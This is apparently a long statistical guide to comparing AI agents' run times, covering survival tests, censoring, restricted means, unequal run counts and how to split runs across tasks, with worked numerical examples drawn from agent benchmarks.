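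The rank-sum test works better than the log-rank test for log-normal times, because the hazard ratio falls over time. With a log-spread of 1 and medians of 60 minutes for A and 30 for B, B's hazard is 4.5 times A's after 5 minutes, 1.6 times after an hour and 1.3 times after four hours. For a small difference in log-normal times, the log-rank test needs about 17% more runs than the rank-sum test if there is no budget. Neither test needs many more runs than the other, even in the other's best case, so an evaluator who has a single budget for all runs can reasonably use either.

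Crossing curves weaken the log-rank test more seriously. The test adds up observed minus expected successes, so an early lead for one system cancels a later lead for the other. In the example of G and H, G has three of the first four successes, 1.1 more than the 1.9 expected. It has none of the other eight, when 4.6 were expected. Overall, G has 3.5 fewer successes than expected, and the p-value is 0.036 in H's favor. If G had had a few more of the early successes, the test might have found no significant difference, even though the two systems behave very differently.

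Some versions of the log-rank test give more weight to early or late successes. *The Inverse Log-Rank Test* reports a data set whose curves separate late, where the ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.27, a version weighted toward late events gives 0.015, and other weightings give values as high as 0.85. An evaluator who picks the weights after seeing the curves can therefore change the conclusion. A safer option is a joint test, which checks for both an overall difference and a hazard ratio that changes over time. According to *An approach to trial design and analysis*, a joint test needs about 20% more events than the log-rank test when the hazard ratio is constant.

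### When censoring depends on how the run is going

Survival methods assume that the time at which a run is stopped is unrelated to when it would have succeeded. This holds if the budget is fixed in advance, but not if an evaluator watches the runs and stops the ones that look hopeless. Li and Small (2021), in *Randomization-based Test for Censored Outcomes*, prove that under this assumption the log-rank test is valid in large samples if subjects are assigned to groups at random, even when the stopping times differ between the groups. If stopping is related to the outcome, the data alone can't reveal the difference. Their example is a heart trial in which doctors could end the study medication for patients who remained ill.

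The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that a censored run would have gone on to succeed at the same rate as the runs still going. That assumption also fails if the system gives up and the evaluator records the run as censored at that moment. If the evaluator censored G's seven failures at 14 minutes, only the first four successes would count, and the log-rank test would put G ahead with a p-value of 0.27, instead of H with a p-value of 0.036.

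The remedy is to count such a run as unfinished until the budget runs out, even though it can no longer succeed. Medical statisticians call this kind of failure a competing risk, meaning an event that prevents the one they are studying, such as death from another cause. *Analysis and design of randomised clinical trials involving competing risks endpoints* also bases its sample sizes on Schoenfeld's formula, so the evaluator still works out how many successes are needed and divides that number by the expected success rate to get the number of runs.

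### Restricted mean time

The restricted mean is the average run time up to the budget, with every unsuccessful run counted at the full budget. It equals the area under the Kaplan-Meier curve from zero to the budget, and is calculated that way when some runs were stopped early. With a four-hour budget, G's restricted mean is 170.5 minutes and H's is 68.5.

Studies of language-model agents have started to use it. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the average number of steps, out of 20, that agents hold out before claiming a payoff. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) reports how many minutes agents wait before eating an imaginary marshmallow. Longer times are better in both studies, unlike in a comparison of run times.

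Unlike a hazard ratio, the restricted mean is in minutes or tokens and makes sense when the curves cross. It also has good power, because the budget cuts off the long tail that makes ordinary means unreliable. If A and B have log-normal times with a log-spread of 1 and a one-hour budget, their restricted means are 45.7 and 33.4 minutes. Detecting the difference between the systems takes about 38 runs of each with the restricted mean, 41 with the rank-sum test, about 43 with the log-rank test and 55 with success rates alone.

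The restricted mean counts a G run that gave up after 14 minutes as taking four hours. That is appropriate if a failure leaves the user with nothing, but not if the user can see that the run has failed and start another. G spent 123 minutes on its ten runs and succeeded three times, or 41 minutes per success, while H spent 685 minutes, or 76 per success. If failed runs are restarted immediately, G is the faster system after all. When a wrong answer can look right, the user needs a reliable check to know when to restart.

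### The budget is part of the result

Because the curves of G and H cross, which system is ahead depends on the budget. With a 15-minute budget, G has the lower restricted mean, at 13 minutes compared with 14.5 for H, but with a four-hour budget H is far ahead. Even when the ranking stays the same, the size of the gap changes. The restricted means of A and B are 12 minutes apart with a one-hour budget and 37 minutes apart with a four-hour budget.

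The same time limit can affect some systems far more than others. In ClawBench, the share of runs that reached the 30-minute limit without succeeding ranged from 2.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 48.4% for GLM-5. GLM-5's median run lasted 1,734 seconds, just short of the 1,800-second limit. A longer limit could raise its success rate of 24.2% considerably but could hardly change Haiku's 18.3%, so the comparison between them depends partly on the limit. In Morpheus.AI, only 4 of 225 runs with GPT-6.1 Sol reached the four-hour limit, so a longer one would have made almost no difference.

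Small budgets are a particular concern for safety evaluators because a dangerous ability may appear only late in a run. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests run with the security company Irregular. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt at hacking tasks, and they solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Newer models gained more from the larger budgets than older ones did, so a small budget would understate the progress between them.

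AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate the success rates precisely, and that the pattern may not hold outside hacking. Results from METR suggest that it doesn't hold for all software tasks. Even so, a curve that is still rising at the budget gives little indication of where it will level off.

An evaluator can learn more without continuing every stopped run by extending a random sample of them. Maor Lotan and colleagues use this idea to predict how many steps an agent will need for a task. They continue some runs, chosen with known probabilities, and weight each one to represent those they didn't continue. For example, if 40 runs reach a one-hour budget, the evaluator could continue ten of them to four hours and count each as four runs. The choice must be random, because continuing only the promising runs would make the system look better than it is.

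## What if one system has many more runs than the other?

Extra runs of one system make a comparison more sensitive, but only up to a limit set by the number of runs of the other. With 10 runs of a new system, even an unlimited number of runs of an old one gives no more power than 20 runs of each. If one system's run times vary much more than the other's, unequal counts can also cause false positives or false negatives in the rank-sum test.

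Run counts easily become unequal. An evaluator who uses an old model as the baseline in every comparison builds up runs of it over months, while a new model may be expensive, or available for only a few days before its release. In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), which model has more runs depends on the token budget. For a simulated attack on a corporate network, the institute had ten runs of Mythos Preview with up to 100 million tokens each. It had 15 runs of the older Claude Opus 4.5 with up to 10 million tokens, but only five with up to 100 million.

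Old runs help only if they are still comparable to the new ones. If the harness or the servers have changed since, the comparison is biased, and adding more old runs won't remove the bias.

### The harmonic mean rule

With m runs of one system and n of the other, and identical run-time distributions, the share of pairs that one system wins has a variance of about

(1/12)(1/m + 1/n).

With h runs of each system, the variance is (1/12)(2/h). The two designs are equally precise when 2/h = 1/m + 1/n, which gives

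h = 2mn/(m + n).

This is the harmonic mean of the two counts, and it is always closer to the smaller one. For 100 runs and 10 runs it is 2,000/110, or about 18. As m grows without limit, 1/m approaches zero and h approaches 2n, so old runs can at most double the value of the new ones.

Suppose A is the old system, B is the new one and is twice as fast, and the log-spread is 1. Noether's formula asks for 37 runs of each, so the evaluator needs a harmonic mean of 37:

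| Runs of B | Runs of A needed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 37 | 74 |
| 30 | 49 | 79 |
| 25 | 72 | 97 |
| 22 | 117 | 139 |
| 20 | 247 | 267 |
| 19 | 703 | 722 |
| 18 | no number is enough | – |

The first few runs cut from B can be replaced with few extra runs of A. Going from 37 runs of B to 30 requires only 12 more runs of A, but going from 20 to 19 requires 456 more.

Near the limit, these counts are very sensitive to small errors in the formula. The more accurate method of Shieh and colleagues lowers the requirement for equal counts only from 37 to 36, but with 20 runs of B it lowers the number of runs of A from 247 to about 150. By that method, even 18 runs of B are just enough, with more than 600 of A. With 17 runs of B, the power can't reach 80% by either method.

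An evaluator with 100 old runs and 10 new ones shouldn't discard 90 old runs to make the counts equal. Ten runs of each system would detect the twofold difference just over a quarter of the time, while using all 110 runs would detect it about half the time. Even an unlimited number of old runs would raise that only to about 54%.

### The smallest counts that can reach significance

A single new run can't produce a significant result unless there are at least 39 old ones. If the systems are identical, the new run is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the finishing order. The most lopsided results are first place and last place, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/40, or exactly 5%. With more than one new run, the requirement falls quickly:

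| New runs | Fewest old runs that can give p ≤ 0.05 | Smallest p-value with those counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.029 |

The split therefore matters even when the total is the same. Eight runs can reach significance when split 4 and 4 or 5 and 3, but not 6 and 2, where the smallest possible p-value is 2/28, or about 0.07.

These counts make a significant result possible but not likely. If B is twice as fast as A, a single run of B is faster than all 39 runs of A only about 9% of the time. Even with unlimited runs of A, the power would be only about 10%, because the one run of B would still have to be faster than 97.5% of A's runs.

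### Why an even split is usually best

If neither system has any runs yet, the evaluator can choose the split. Bürkner, Doebler and Holling (2017), in *Optimal design of the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney-test*, calculate how many more runs in total an uneven split needs to match the power of an even one. If w is the share of runs that go to one system, the extra cost is

1/(4w(1 − w)) − 1.

A 55 to 45 split requires 1% more runs in total than an even split, a 2 to 1 split requires 12.5% more, and a 4 to 1 split requires 56% more. For A and B, a 4 to 1 split means about 93 runs of one system and 23 of the other, or 116 in total instead of 74. A 10 to 1 split requires about three times as many runs as an even split.

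Bürkner and colleagues prove that an even split of runs is best in large samples when the two distributions are symmetric and have the same shape. If run times are log-normal and their logarithms have the same spread for both systems, the logarithms meet this condition. They also tried bell curves with standard deviations differing by up to a factor of three, and several skewed distributions. The best split was sometimes uneven in these cases, but an even split lost almost no power. They did not test distributions with several peaks, which an agent could produce by switching between a fast strategy and a slow one.

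Happ and colleagues explain when an uneven split is better. Their formula for the total number of runs, with t as A's share of them, is

N = [1.96σ + 0.84√(tσ_B² + (1 − t)σ_A²)]² / (t(1 − t)(p − 0.5)²).

Here σ_A² is the variance of the share of B's distribution that is faster than a random run of A, and σ_B² is the variance of the share of A's distribution that is slower than a random run of B. The system with the larger variance should get more runs, but the variances affect only the second term in the numerator, usually the smaller one. The factor t(1 − t) is a reason to split the runs evenly, but it changes little near an even split.

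In their four examples with real data, the best share for the first group was between 0.49 and 0.52. Compared with an even split, the best split needed one fewer patient out of 48 in an epilepsy trial and three fewer out of 1,754 in a study of kidney disease. It needed the same number of rats in a study of nasal damage and, because of rounding, one more rat in a study of kidney weights. In one simulation, σ was 53% larger for one group than for the other. The best share was 0.47, but the even split needed only 0.3% more observations.

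When there are few runs, power can depend slightly on which system has more of them. Mollan and colleagues simulated exponentially distributed times with 12 runs of one system and 6 of the other. With a win probability of 0.9, the power was 90% when the slower system had 12 runs and 86% when the faster one did. With a win probability of 0.7, the power was slightly higher when the faster system had 12 runs, at 26% compared with 24%.

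This happens because, for exponential times, extra runs of the slower system reduce the variation in U more than extra runs of the faster one. Less variation makes a significant result more likely if the expected result is past the threshold for significance, and less likely if it isn't. An evaluator who plans for 80% power expects a result past the threshold, so any spare runs should go to the slower system.

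### When runs differ in price

An even split minimizes the number of runs, not their cost. Suppose a run of A costs c_A and a run of B costs c_B. One more run of A reduces 1/m by about 1/m², so a dollar spent on A reduces it by 1/(c_A m²). At the best split, a dollar spent on either system buys the same improvement:

c_A m² = c_B n², so m/n = √(c_B/c_A).

The run counts are therefore inversely proportional to the square roots of the prices. If a run of B costs four times as much as a run of A, the evaluator should do twice as many runs of A as of B. In the example, 56 runs of A and 28 of B cost 9% less than 37 of each. If a run of B costs 100 times as much, the evaluator should do roughly ten times as many runs of A. By Noether's formula, 247 runs of A and 20 of B then cost 40% less than 37 of each.

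The budget may be machine time rather than money. With a log-spread of 1, A's runs last 99 minutes on average and B's 49, so the evaluator should run B about 1.4 times as often as A. This saves only about 3 hours, since 32 runs of A and 44 of B take 89 hours and an even split takes 92. Unless one system's runs take several times as much money or time as the other's, an even split is good enough. If runs of the old system already exist, the evaluator should use all the comparable ones and spend the whole budget on the new system.

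### False positives when one system is more erratic

The calculations so far assume that the two systems' run times vary about equally. Suppose instead that neither system tends to finish first, but one is steady and the other erratic. The rank-sum test still assumes that the share of pairs won has a variance of (1/12)(1/m + 1/n). By Happ and colleagues' formula, the true variance is about

σ_A²/m + σ_B²/n.

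If the distributions are identical, both σ² values are 1/12 and the two formulas agree. In the extreme case, each run of the erratic system is either faster than all the steady runs or slower than all of them, with equal probability. The erratic system's σ² is then 1/4, the variance of a coin flip scored 0 or 1. The steady system's σ² is 0, because every steady run is faster than the same half of the erratic distribution.

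Take 10 runs of such an erratic system and 100 of a steady one:

1. The true variance is 0.25/10 + 0/100 = 0.025, so the standard deviation is 0.158.
2. The test assumes a variance of (1/12)(1/10 + 1/100) = 0.0092, or a standard deviation of 0.096.
3. It reports a difference when the share of pairs won is more than 1.96 × 0.096 = 0.188 away from 0.5.
4. That is only 1.19 true standard deviations, and a bell curve goes beyond this distance in one direction or the other about 24% of the time.

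The bell curve therefore puts the false-positive rate near 24% instead of 5%, but it is a rough approximation for ten coin flips. The exact rate for these run counts is 34%, because a false positive occurs whenever seven or more of the ten erratic runs fall on the same side of the steady ones.

When the erratic system has 100 runs and the steady one has 10, the true standard deviation is only 0.05, and the test gives a false positive less than once in 5,000 comparisons. The test is also much less likely to detect a small real difference, because its threshold for the gap is far higher than the data require. With equal run counts, the false-positive rate in the extreme case is about 11%.

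Less extreme differences also cause trouble. Nowak, Pauly and Brunner (2022), in *The nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in small samples*, simulated bell curves with the same center but different widths, with 100,000 repetitions for each combination. Because the test uses only ranks, their results also hold for log-normal times with equal medians and log-spreads that differ by the same factor:

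| Steady runs | Erratic runs | False positives, log-spreads differ threefold | False positives, log-spreads differ fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 15 | 14.6% | 17.4% |
| 30 | 15 | 10.6% | 12.6% |
| 15 | 15 | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| 15 | 30 | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| 15 | 75 | 0.6% | 0.4% |

A threefold difference in spread is plausible for agents, since log-spreads of 0.35 and 1 differ by nearly that much. The imbalance would be of the harmful kind if a well-tested old model had steady run times and a new model sometimes took a completely different approach. Adding more runs of the old model would then make the problem worse.

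Giving both systems the same number of runs reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it. Colas and colleagues compared two distributions with two humps each, one distribution twice as wide as the other, using the same number of runs for both. The rank-sum test's false-positive rate was above 10% at every sample size they tried. If both agents have a quick strategy and a slow one, a fairly small difference in spread could come close to the extreme case.

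### The Brunner-Munzel test

The Brunner-Munzel test estimates the same win probability as the rank-sum test but measures the variation of each system's runs separately. It has the same relation to the rank-sum test as Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume equal variances, has to the ordinary t-test. Its statistic is

W = (estimated win probability − 0.5) / √(s_A²/m + s_B²/n),

where s_A² and s_B² are estimates of σ_A² and σ_B² from the data.

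For the five runs each of A (24, 41, 66, 110 and 190 minutes) and B (9, 18, 33, 52 and 75 minutes), the calculation goes like this:

1. For each run of B, find the share of A's runs that it beats. The shares are 1, 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.76, which is B's estimated win probability.
2. Calculate their variance, dividing by one less than the number of runs. This gives s_B² = 0.068.
3. For each run of A, find the share of B's runs that beat it. The shares are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 1, so s_A² is also 0.068.
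4. The standard error is √(0.068/5 + 0.068/5) = 0.165, and W is 0.26/0.165 = 1.58.
5. Compare W with a t-distribution, which is a bell curve with heavier tails. Its degrees of freedom, which determine how heavy the tails are, equal (s_A²/m + s_B²/n)² divided by (s_A²/m)²/(m − 1) + (s_B²/n)²/(n − 1). Here that is 8, and the p-value is 0.15.

The exact rank-sum test gave 0.22 for the same data.

The benefit appears when both the spreads and the run counts differ. In the extreme case with 10 erratic runs and 100 steady ones, the Brunner-Munzel test gives a false positive in about 2% of comparisons, compared with 34% for the rank-sum test. Nowak and colleagues tested a version of the Brunner-Munzel test that calculates the degrees of freedom as if each system had two fewer runs. With bell-shaped data, its false-positive rate stayed between 3.5% and 5.3% for every combination of run counts and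 spreads they tried. With 75 steady runs and 15 erratic ones, it was 5.0%.

The best split can also change with the test. For the Brunner-Munzel test, the run counts should be proportional to σ_A and σ_B when runs of both systems cost the same. If the log-spreads are 0.35 and 1 and the win probability is close to 0.5, the system with the larger log-spread should get about three times as many runs as the other. This split needs about a fifth fewer runs in total than an even one.

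The ordinary Brunner-Munzel test is unreliable with very few runs, because it estimates two variances from them. Suppose each system has four runs and B wins 15 of the 16 pairs. The test gives a p-value of 0.003. But if the systems were identical, all 70 possible finishing orders would be equally likely, and 4 of them are at least this lopsided, so the exact p-value is 0.057. If every run of one system beats every run of the other, both estimated variances are zero and W is undefined, even though the evidence is as strong as those run counts allow. Oku notes that an evaluator can replace the zeros with small positive values. With only one run of a system, the test doesn't work, because estimating a variance takes at least two runs.

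When the smaller run count is below about 10, Oku suggests considering a permutation version of the test:

1. Calculate W from the real data.
2. Pool all the run times and randomly relabel m of them as A's and n as B's.
3. Recalculate W, including both variances.
4. Repeat this about 10,000 times, or go through every possible relabeling if there are fewer.
5. Find the share of relabelings with a W at least as high as the real one and the share with a W at least as low. Double the smaller share to get the two-sided p-value.

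If the two distributions are identical, the permutation version keeps the false-positive rate at or below about 5%, even with very few runs. If they differ, that limit is only approximate. In Nowak and colleagues' simulations with bell-shaped data and spreads that were equal or differed threefold, the false-positive rate was between 4.3% and 6.4%. It was highest when the system with steadier run times had 10 runs and the more erratic one had 7. The permutation version has the same smallest possible p-values as the rank-sum test, so with a single new run it can't give a significant result unless there are at least 39 old ones.

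Oku also describes a newer alternative, the C² test, which uses a less biased estimate of the variance. According to the paper that introduced it, the test is more accurate than the Brunner-Munzel test when both systems have at least 15 runs, and stays accurate at a 0.5% significance level. Its developers advise against using it with fewer runs.

### The argument for keeping the rank-sum test

When one system's run times vary more than the other's, their distributions differ, so these "false positives" are arguably correct results for a test of whether the distributions are identical. Fay and Proschan point out in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney or t-test?* that the same decision rule and p-value can go with many different sets of assumptions. For the hypothesis of identical distributions, the exact rank-sum test, unlike the Brunner-Munzel test, guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 5% for any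 run counts, even 39 runs against 1.

The objection is correct, but it helps only if the evaluator wants to know whether anything about the run times has changed, for example after a software update. Even then, the rank-sum test is a poor way to find a difference in spread. In Nowak and colleagues' simulations, it detected a fivefold difference at most 17.4% of the time, even with 90 runs in total. The Brown-Forsythe test would detect a threefold difference with about 12 runs of each system.

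Nowak and colleagues take a win probability of 0.5 as the null hypothesis because most evaluators want to know which system tends to finish first. They treat identical distributions as an extra assumption. If the distributions differ but the win probability is 0.5, an evaluator who gets a significant rank-sum result will wrongly conclude that one system tends to be faster. The Brunner-Munzel test is the better choice when the distributions differ, and evaluators should use its permutation version if either system has fewer than about ten runs. With equal counts and similar spreads, the two tests will usually agree. An evaluator who expects unequal counts should choose one of the tests before seeing the times.

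## How should runs be divided among many tasks?

An evaluator who wants to know which of two systems is faster on a certain kind of task should use many tasks with only a few runs on each, because repeated runs of one task reveal little about other tasks. If only a fixed list of tasks matters, more runs on each will show which system is faster on them. In both cases, the evaluator should run both systems on the same tasks and compare their times within each task.

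### Why pooled run times mislead

Suppose A and B each make two runs on six tasks, and every run succeeds:

| Task | A's run times (minutes) | B's run times (minutes) | Pairs B wins, out of 4 | A's typical time ÷ B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 9 | 3, 5 | 4 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 14, 20 | 8, 17 | 3 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 30, 52 | 18, 26 | 4 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 70, 95 | 64, 130 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 160, 280 | 75, 120 | 4 | 2.23 |
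| 6 | 400, 610 | 190, 450 | 3 | 1.69 |

B is faster in 20 of the 24 pairs in which both runs are on the same task. But a rank-sum test on the pooled times compares each of A's 12 runs with each of B's 12. B is faster in only 84 of those 144 pairs, and the p-value is about 0.5. This happens because 120 of the pairs compare runs on different tasks. For example, B's 75-minute run is very fast for task 5 but slower than all six of A's runs on the first three tasks.

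Pooling runs across tasks mostly hides differences between the systems if both have the same number of runs on each task, but it can create false differences if they don't. Suppose A and B are equally fast on each of two tasks, one easy and one much harder, but A has nine runs of the easy task and one of the hard task, while B has the reverse. A will then be faster in about 90 of the 100 pairs of runs.

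### The design effect

Pooling also treats every run as a separate piece of evidence about tasks in general. Let r be the correlation within a task, which is the share of the total variance in log times that comes from differences between tasks. With m runs on each task, the variance of the average log time is

1 + (m − 1)r

times what it would be if every run were on a different task. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. With 20 tasks, 5 runs of each and r = 0.6, it is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, so the 100 runs carry as much information as about 29 runs on separate tasks. Even unlimited runs of the same 20 tasks would be worth only 20/0.6, or about 33.

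This calculation applies to one system's average log time or success rate over all tasks of a kind. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that, for success rates, r is the variance of the success probability across tasks divided by s(1 − s), where s is the average success rate. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), each model attempted 15 tasks five times. Success-rate confidence intervals that ignored the grouping by task were typically about 1.5 times too narrow, which corresponds to a design effect of about 2.25.

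The loss is usually much smaller when two systems are compared on the same tasks. A hard task slows both systems, so its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their times. The loss then depends on how much this ratio varies from task to task. Suppose the log-spread within a task is 1 and r is 0.6 for each system. If A and B attempt different sets of 20 tasks, five times each, the 95% interval for the ratio of their typical times extends a factor of 2.2 in either direction. If they attempt the same 20 tasks, and the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.5 across tasks, the factor is 1.4.

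Using the same tasks for both systems doesn't remove variation in the ratio from task to task, which can be large. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (Lamberti, 2026) compared two ways of giving a model feedback on code. Seven models each worked on 36 tasks, 13 times with each kind of feedback, giving 468 pairs of runs per model. For Claude Sonnet, the differences in output tokens between the two runs of a pair had a correlation of 0.78 among pairs from the same task. The design effect was 10.3, so the 468 pairs gave about as much information as 45 independent ones. If the kind of feedback made no difference on average across such tasks, a test that treated the pairs as independent would still find a difference more than half the time.

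*Sample size estimation for power and accuracy* (Campelo and Takahashi, 2018) calls this mistake pseudoreplication. It can affect planning as well as analysis. Lamberti, for example, chose the number of runs with a calculation that assumed independent pairs, and later acknowledged that the calculation didn't apply.

### Comparing ranks within each task

Van Elteren's test, published in 1960, performs a rank-sum comparison on each task and combines the results. For the six tasks above:

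1. Count B's wins on each task: 4, 3, 4, 2, 4 and 3, for a total of 20.
2. If the systems are equally fast, the count on each task has a mean of 2 and a variance of 2 × 2 × 5/12 = 1.67, by the usual rank-sum formula.
3. Add these up over the six tasks. The expected total is 12 and its variance is 10, so the standard deviation is 3.16.
4. The observed total is 8/3.16 = 2.53 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a p-value of 0.011. Counting every possible order of the runs gives an exact p-value of 0.015.

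B's within-task win probability is 20/24, or 0.83, compared with 0.58 in the pooled data.

When tasks have different numbers of runs, the test needs to weight them. *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (2026) warns that without weights, larger groups can outweigh smaller ones. The SAS software described in *The NPAR1WAY Procedure* divides each task's rank sum by n + 1, where n is the total number of runs on that task by both systems. A task with ten runs of each system has 100 pairs of runs to compare, and a task with two runs of each has 4. Dividing by 21 and 5 reduces the ratio of their influence from 25 to about 6, close to the ratio of their run counts, which is 5. In the example, all tasks have the same number of runs, so weighting doesn't affect the result.

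The test works even with very few runs per task. According to SAS's *Van Elteren test for nonparametric two-way analysis*, its validity depends on the total number of observations, not the number in each group. But ranks within a small group contain less information, so with m runs of each system per task, the test needs about 1 + 1/(2m) times as many runs as Noether's formula gives. If B is twice as fast as A on every task and the log-spread is 1, each system needs about 41 runs in total at five per task, 46 at two and 56 at one. With one run of each system per task, the test becomes the sign test, which only counts how many tasks each system was faster on.

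Failed runs are easy to include, because the evaluator can rank them last on their own task.

### One ratio per task

The second method reduces each task to a single number, the average logarithm of A's times minus the average logarithm of B's. Exponentiating these differences gives the ratios in the last column of the table. Their geometric mean is 1.6, so A typically takes 1.6 times as long as B.

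A signed-rank test then ranks the six log ratios by size, ignoring their signs. Only task 4 favors A, and its log ratio is the smallest, so A's rank sum is 1 out of a possible 21. If neither system were faster, each of the 2⁶ = 64 patterns of signs would be equally likely. Four of them are at least this lopsided, so the p-value is 4/64, or 0.06. Even if all six tasks had favored B, the p-value would only have fallen to 2/64, or 0.03.

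Taking logarithms matters because differences in minutes depend heavily on the longest tasks. Hill, Wissow and Ruml found in *Comparing Planners* that the differences between two planning programs' run times were far from a bell curve, so they rejected the paired t-test. They also show how counting wins can mislead. If one planner takes 1, 2 and 3 seconds on three problems and the other takes 0.5, 1.9 and 3,000, the second wins two out of three even though it is a thousand times slower on the last. A signed-rank test on the log ratios favors neither planner, because the rank of the one large loss equals the combined ranks of the two small wins.

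The geometric mean gives every task equal weight. A team paying for a whole workload may care more about the total time, which depends mostly on the long tasks. In the example, A's total is also 1.6 times B's, but Lamberti notes that the two measures can rank the options differently when one is better on small tasks and worse on large ones.

The per-task ratio is harder to calculate when some runs fail. The evaluator can use the ratio of medians if more than half of each system's runs succeed, or the ratio of restricted means.

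### A mixed model

A mixed model analyzes the individual runs and estimates the different sources of variation together:

log run time = difficulty of the task + overall effect of the system + extra effect of the system on this task + variation between runs.

The model can handle different numbers of runs per task, and its variance estimates help in planning the next comparison. But an evaluator who leaves out the third term is assuming that the ratio between the systems is the same on every task, and the repeated runs again count as independent evidence.

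The model also needs enough tasks to estimate how much the ratio varies, and its assumptions about how the data are distributed may be wrong. Lamberti fitted mixed models with a separate effect for each task, but their assumptions about the errors failed even on a log scale. He therefore used them only as a check and based his conclusions on tests that used one difference per task.

### These tasks, or tasks of this kind?

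In the six-task example, van Elteren's test gave a p-value of 0.015 and the signed-rank test on per-task ratios gave 0.06. The p-values differ partly because the tests are used for different questions. Van Elteren's test is used to check whether the systems differ on these six tasks. With enough runs, a difference on just one task would make the result significant. The signed-rank test treats the six tasks as a sample and is used to check whether the systems differ on the wider set of tasks they came from. It has only six observations, however many runs the evaluator does.

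The same data can therefore be precise about one question and vague about the other. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks four times each in two separate sessions. It succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in the first session and 97 in the second. Three standard errors are possible for such a success rate:

- For these 128 tasks, it is about 1.0 percentage point, because most tasks came out the same way every time.
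- The usual formula for 512 independent runs gives 1.75 points.
- For tasks of this kind, it is about 3.0 points, since the variation within tasks implies that r is about 0.66 and the design effect about 3.

The usual formula is wrong for both questions. It is too pessimistic about the tasks tested and too optimistic about new ones.

If the list of tasks is fixed, the only way to add runs is to do more on each task. For conclusions about other tasks, it is more efficient to add tasks. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true log ratio across tasks and s the log-spread within a task. With m runs of each system per task, the estimated log ratio for one task has a variance of

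τ² + 2s²/m.

More runs per task reduce only the second term. Suppose B is typically twice as fast as A, with s = 1 and τ = 0.5, so that A is actually faster on about 8% of tasks. A paired t-test on the log ratios then needs:

| Runs of each system per task | Tasks needed | Total runs of each system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 39 |
| 2 | 23 | 46 |
| 5 | 13 | 65 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |

With six tasks or fewer, no number of runs per task is enough.

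Running each system once per task requires the fewest runs in total. Campelo and Takahashi credit Mauro Birattari with showing this for estimates of average performance, but they object that single runs reveal very little about how a system behaves on any one task. If setting up a task costs as much as c runs of each system, the cheapest number of runs of each system per task is about √(2cs²/τ²). With the values above and c = 2, this number is 4. If the log-spread is 0.35 instead of 1, the number falls to between 1 and 2.

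### Choosing both numbers

Campelo and Takahashi's method calculates the number of tasks and the number of runs per task separately. They developed it for optimization algorithms, but it works for run times if the evaluator takes logarithms first:

1. Choose the smallest average difference worth detecting, measured in standard deviations of the per-task differences. Find the number of tasks from the power of a paired t-test. For half a standard deviation, this is 34 tasks. For a signed-rank test, divide by 0.86, which gives 40.
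2. Choose a target for the standard error of the difference on each task. Campelo and Takahashi suggest that its square should be at most a tenth of the total variance of the per-task differences.
3. Run both systems a few times on a task. Three or four runs are enough if the values follow a bell curve, but strongly skewed data may need 20 or 30.
4. If the standard error is above the target, do one more run of whichever system has too few. The ideal run counts are proportional to the two systems' standard deviations on that task.
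5. Repeat step 4 until the standard error reaches the target or the runs reach a preset maximum. Then go on to the next task.
6. Test the differences, using one value per task.

In their first example, they compared the quality of two algorithms' solutions on 34 problems chosen at random from 217. For each problem, they started with 15 runs of each algorithm and allowed up to 200 runs in total. The initial runs were enough for 15 problems, but 200 runs did not reach the target for three. The method put most of the extra runs where the results varied most. The newer algorithm's results were 38% better on average, with a 95% interval from 24% to 52%.

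The suggested target in step 2 is too strict for expensive agents. With s = 1 and τ = 0.5, it requires 72 runs of each system on every task. Detecting a twofold difference would then take only seven tasks but 504 runs of each system, compared with 39 runs of each at one run per task. If each run costs dollars or takes hours, an evaluator should accept a larger error on each task and use more tasks. Campelo and Takahashi allow for this, since either half of their method can be used without the other.

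### How often repeated agent runs agree

AIs often succeed on every attempt at a task or on none. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed METR's public data on 228 software tasks and 26 AIs. In 83% of the pairings of an AI with a task, the AI's runs either all succeeded or all failed. The expected figure would be about 60% if runs were independent and an AI's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human.

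The gap can arise without one run affecting another, because two tasks that each take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. It still means that many runs of the same task are largely redundant for estimating a time horizon, so Nguyen and Fithian's preferred model gives each run less weight when an AI has many runs on a task.

Repeated runs of the same task agree to a similar degree on other benchmarks. In *Contain, Conform, Compare*, the agent failed all eight runs on 83 of the 128 tasks and succeeded in all eight on 10. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, suggest checking for such agreement by comparing the share of tasks on which every run succeeds with the overall success rate raised to the power of the number of runs. Here the share is 8%, while the overall success rate of 0.195 raised to the eighth power is about two in a million. *Science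 Prediction Universe* (2026) used graded scores instead of success or failure. Across five runs of the Astra Max configuration on each of 29 tasks, the standard deviation was 0.15 within tasks and 0.22 between task averages, which implies an r of roughly two-thirds. Four of the tasks accounted for 71% of the variation between runs of the same task, so a fixed number of runs per task would be too many for most tasks and too few for some.

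These results concern success and scores. An agent that always solves a task can still take very different amounts of time to do so.

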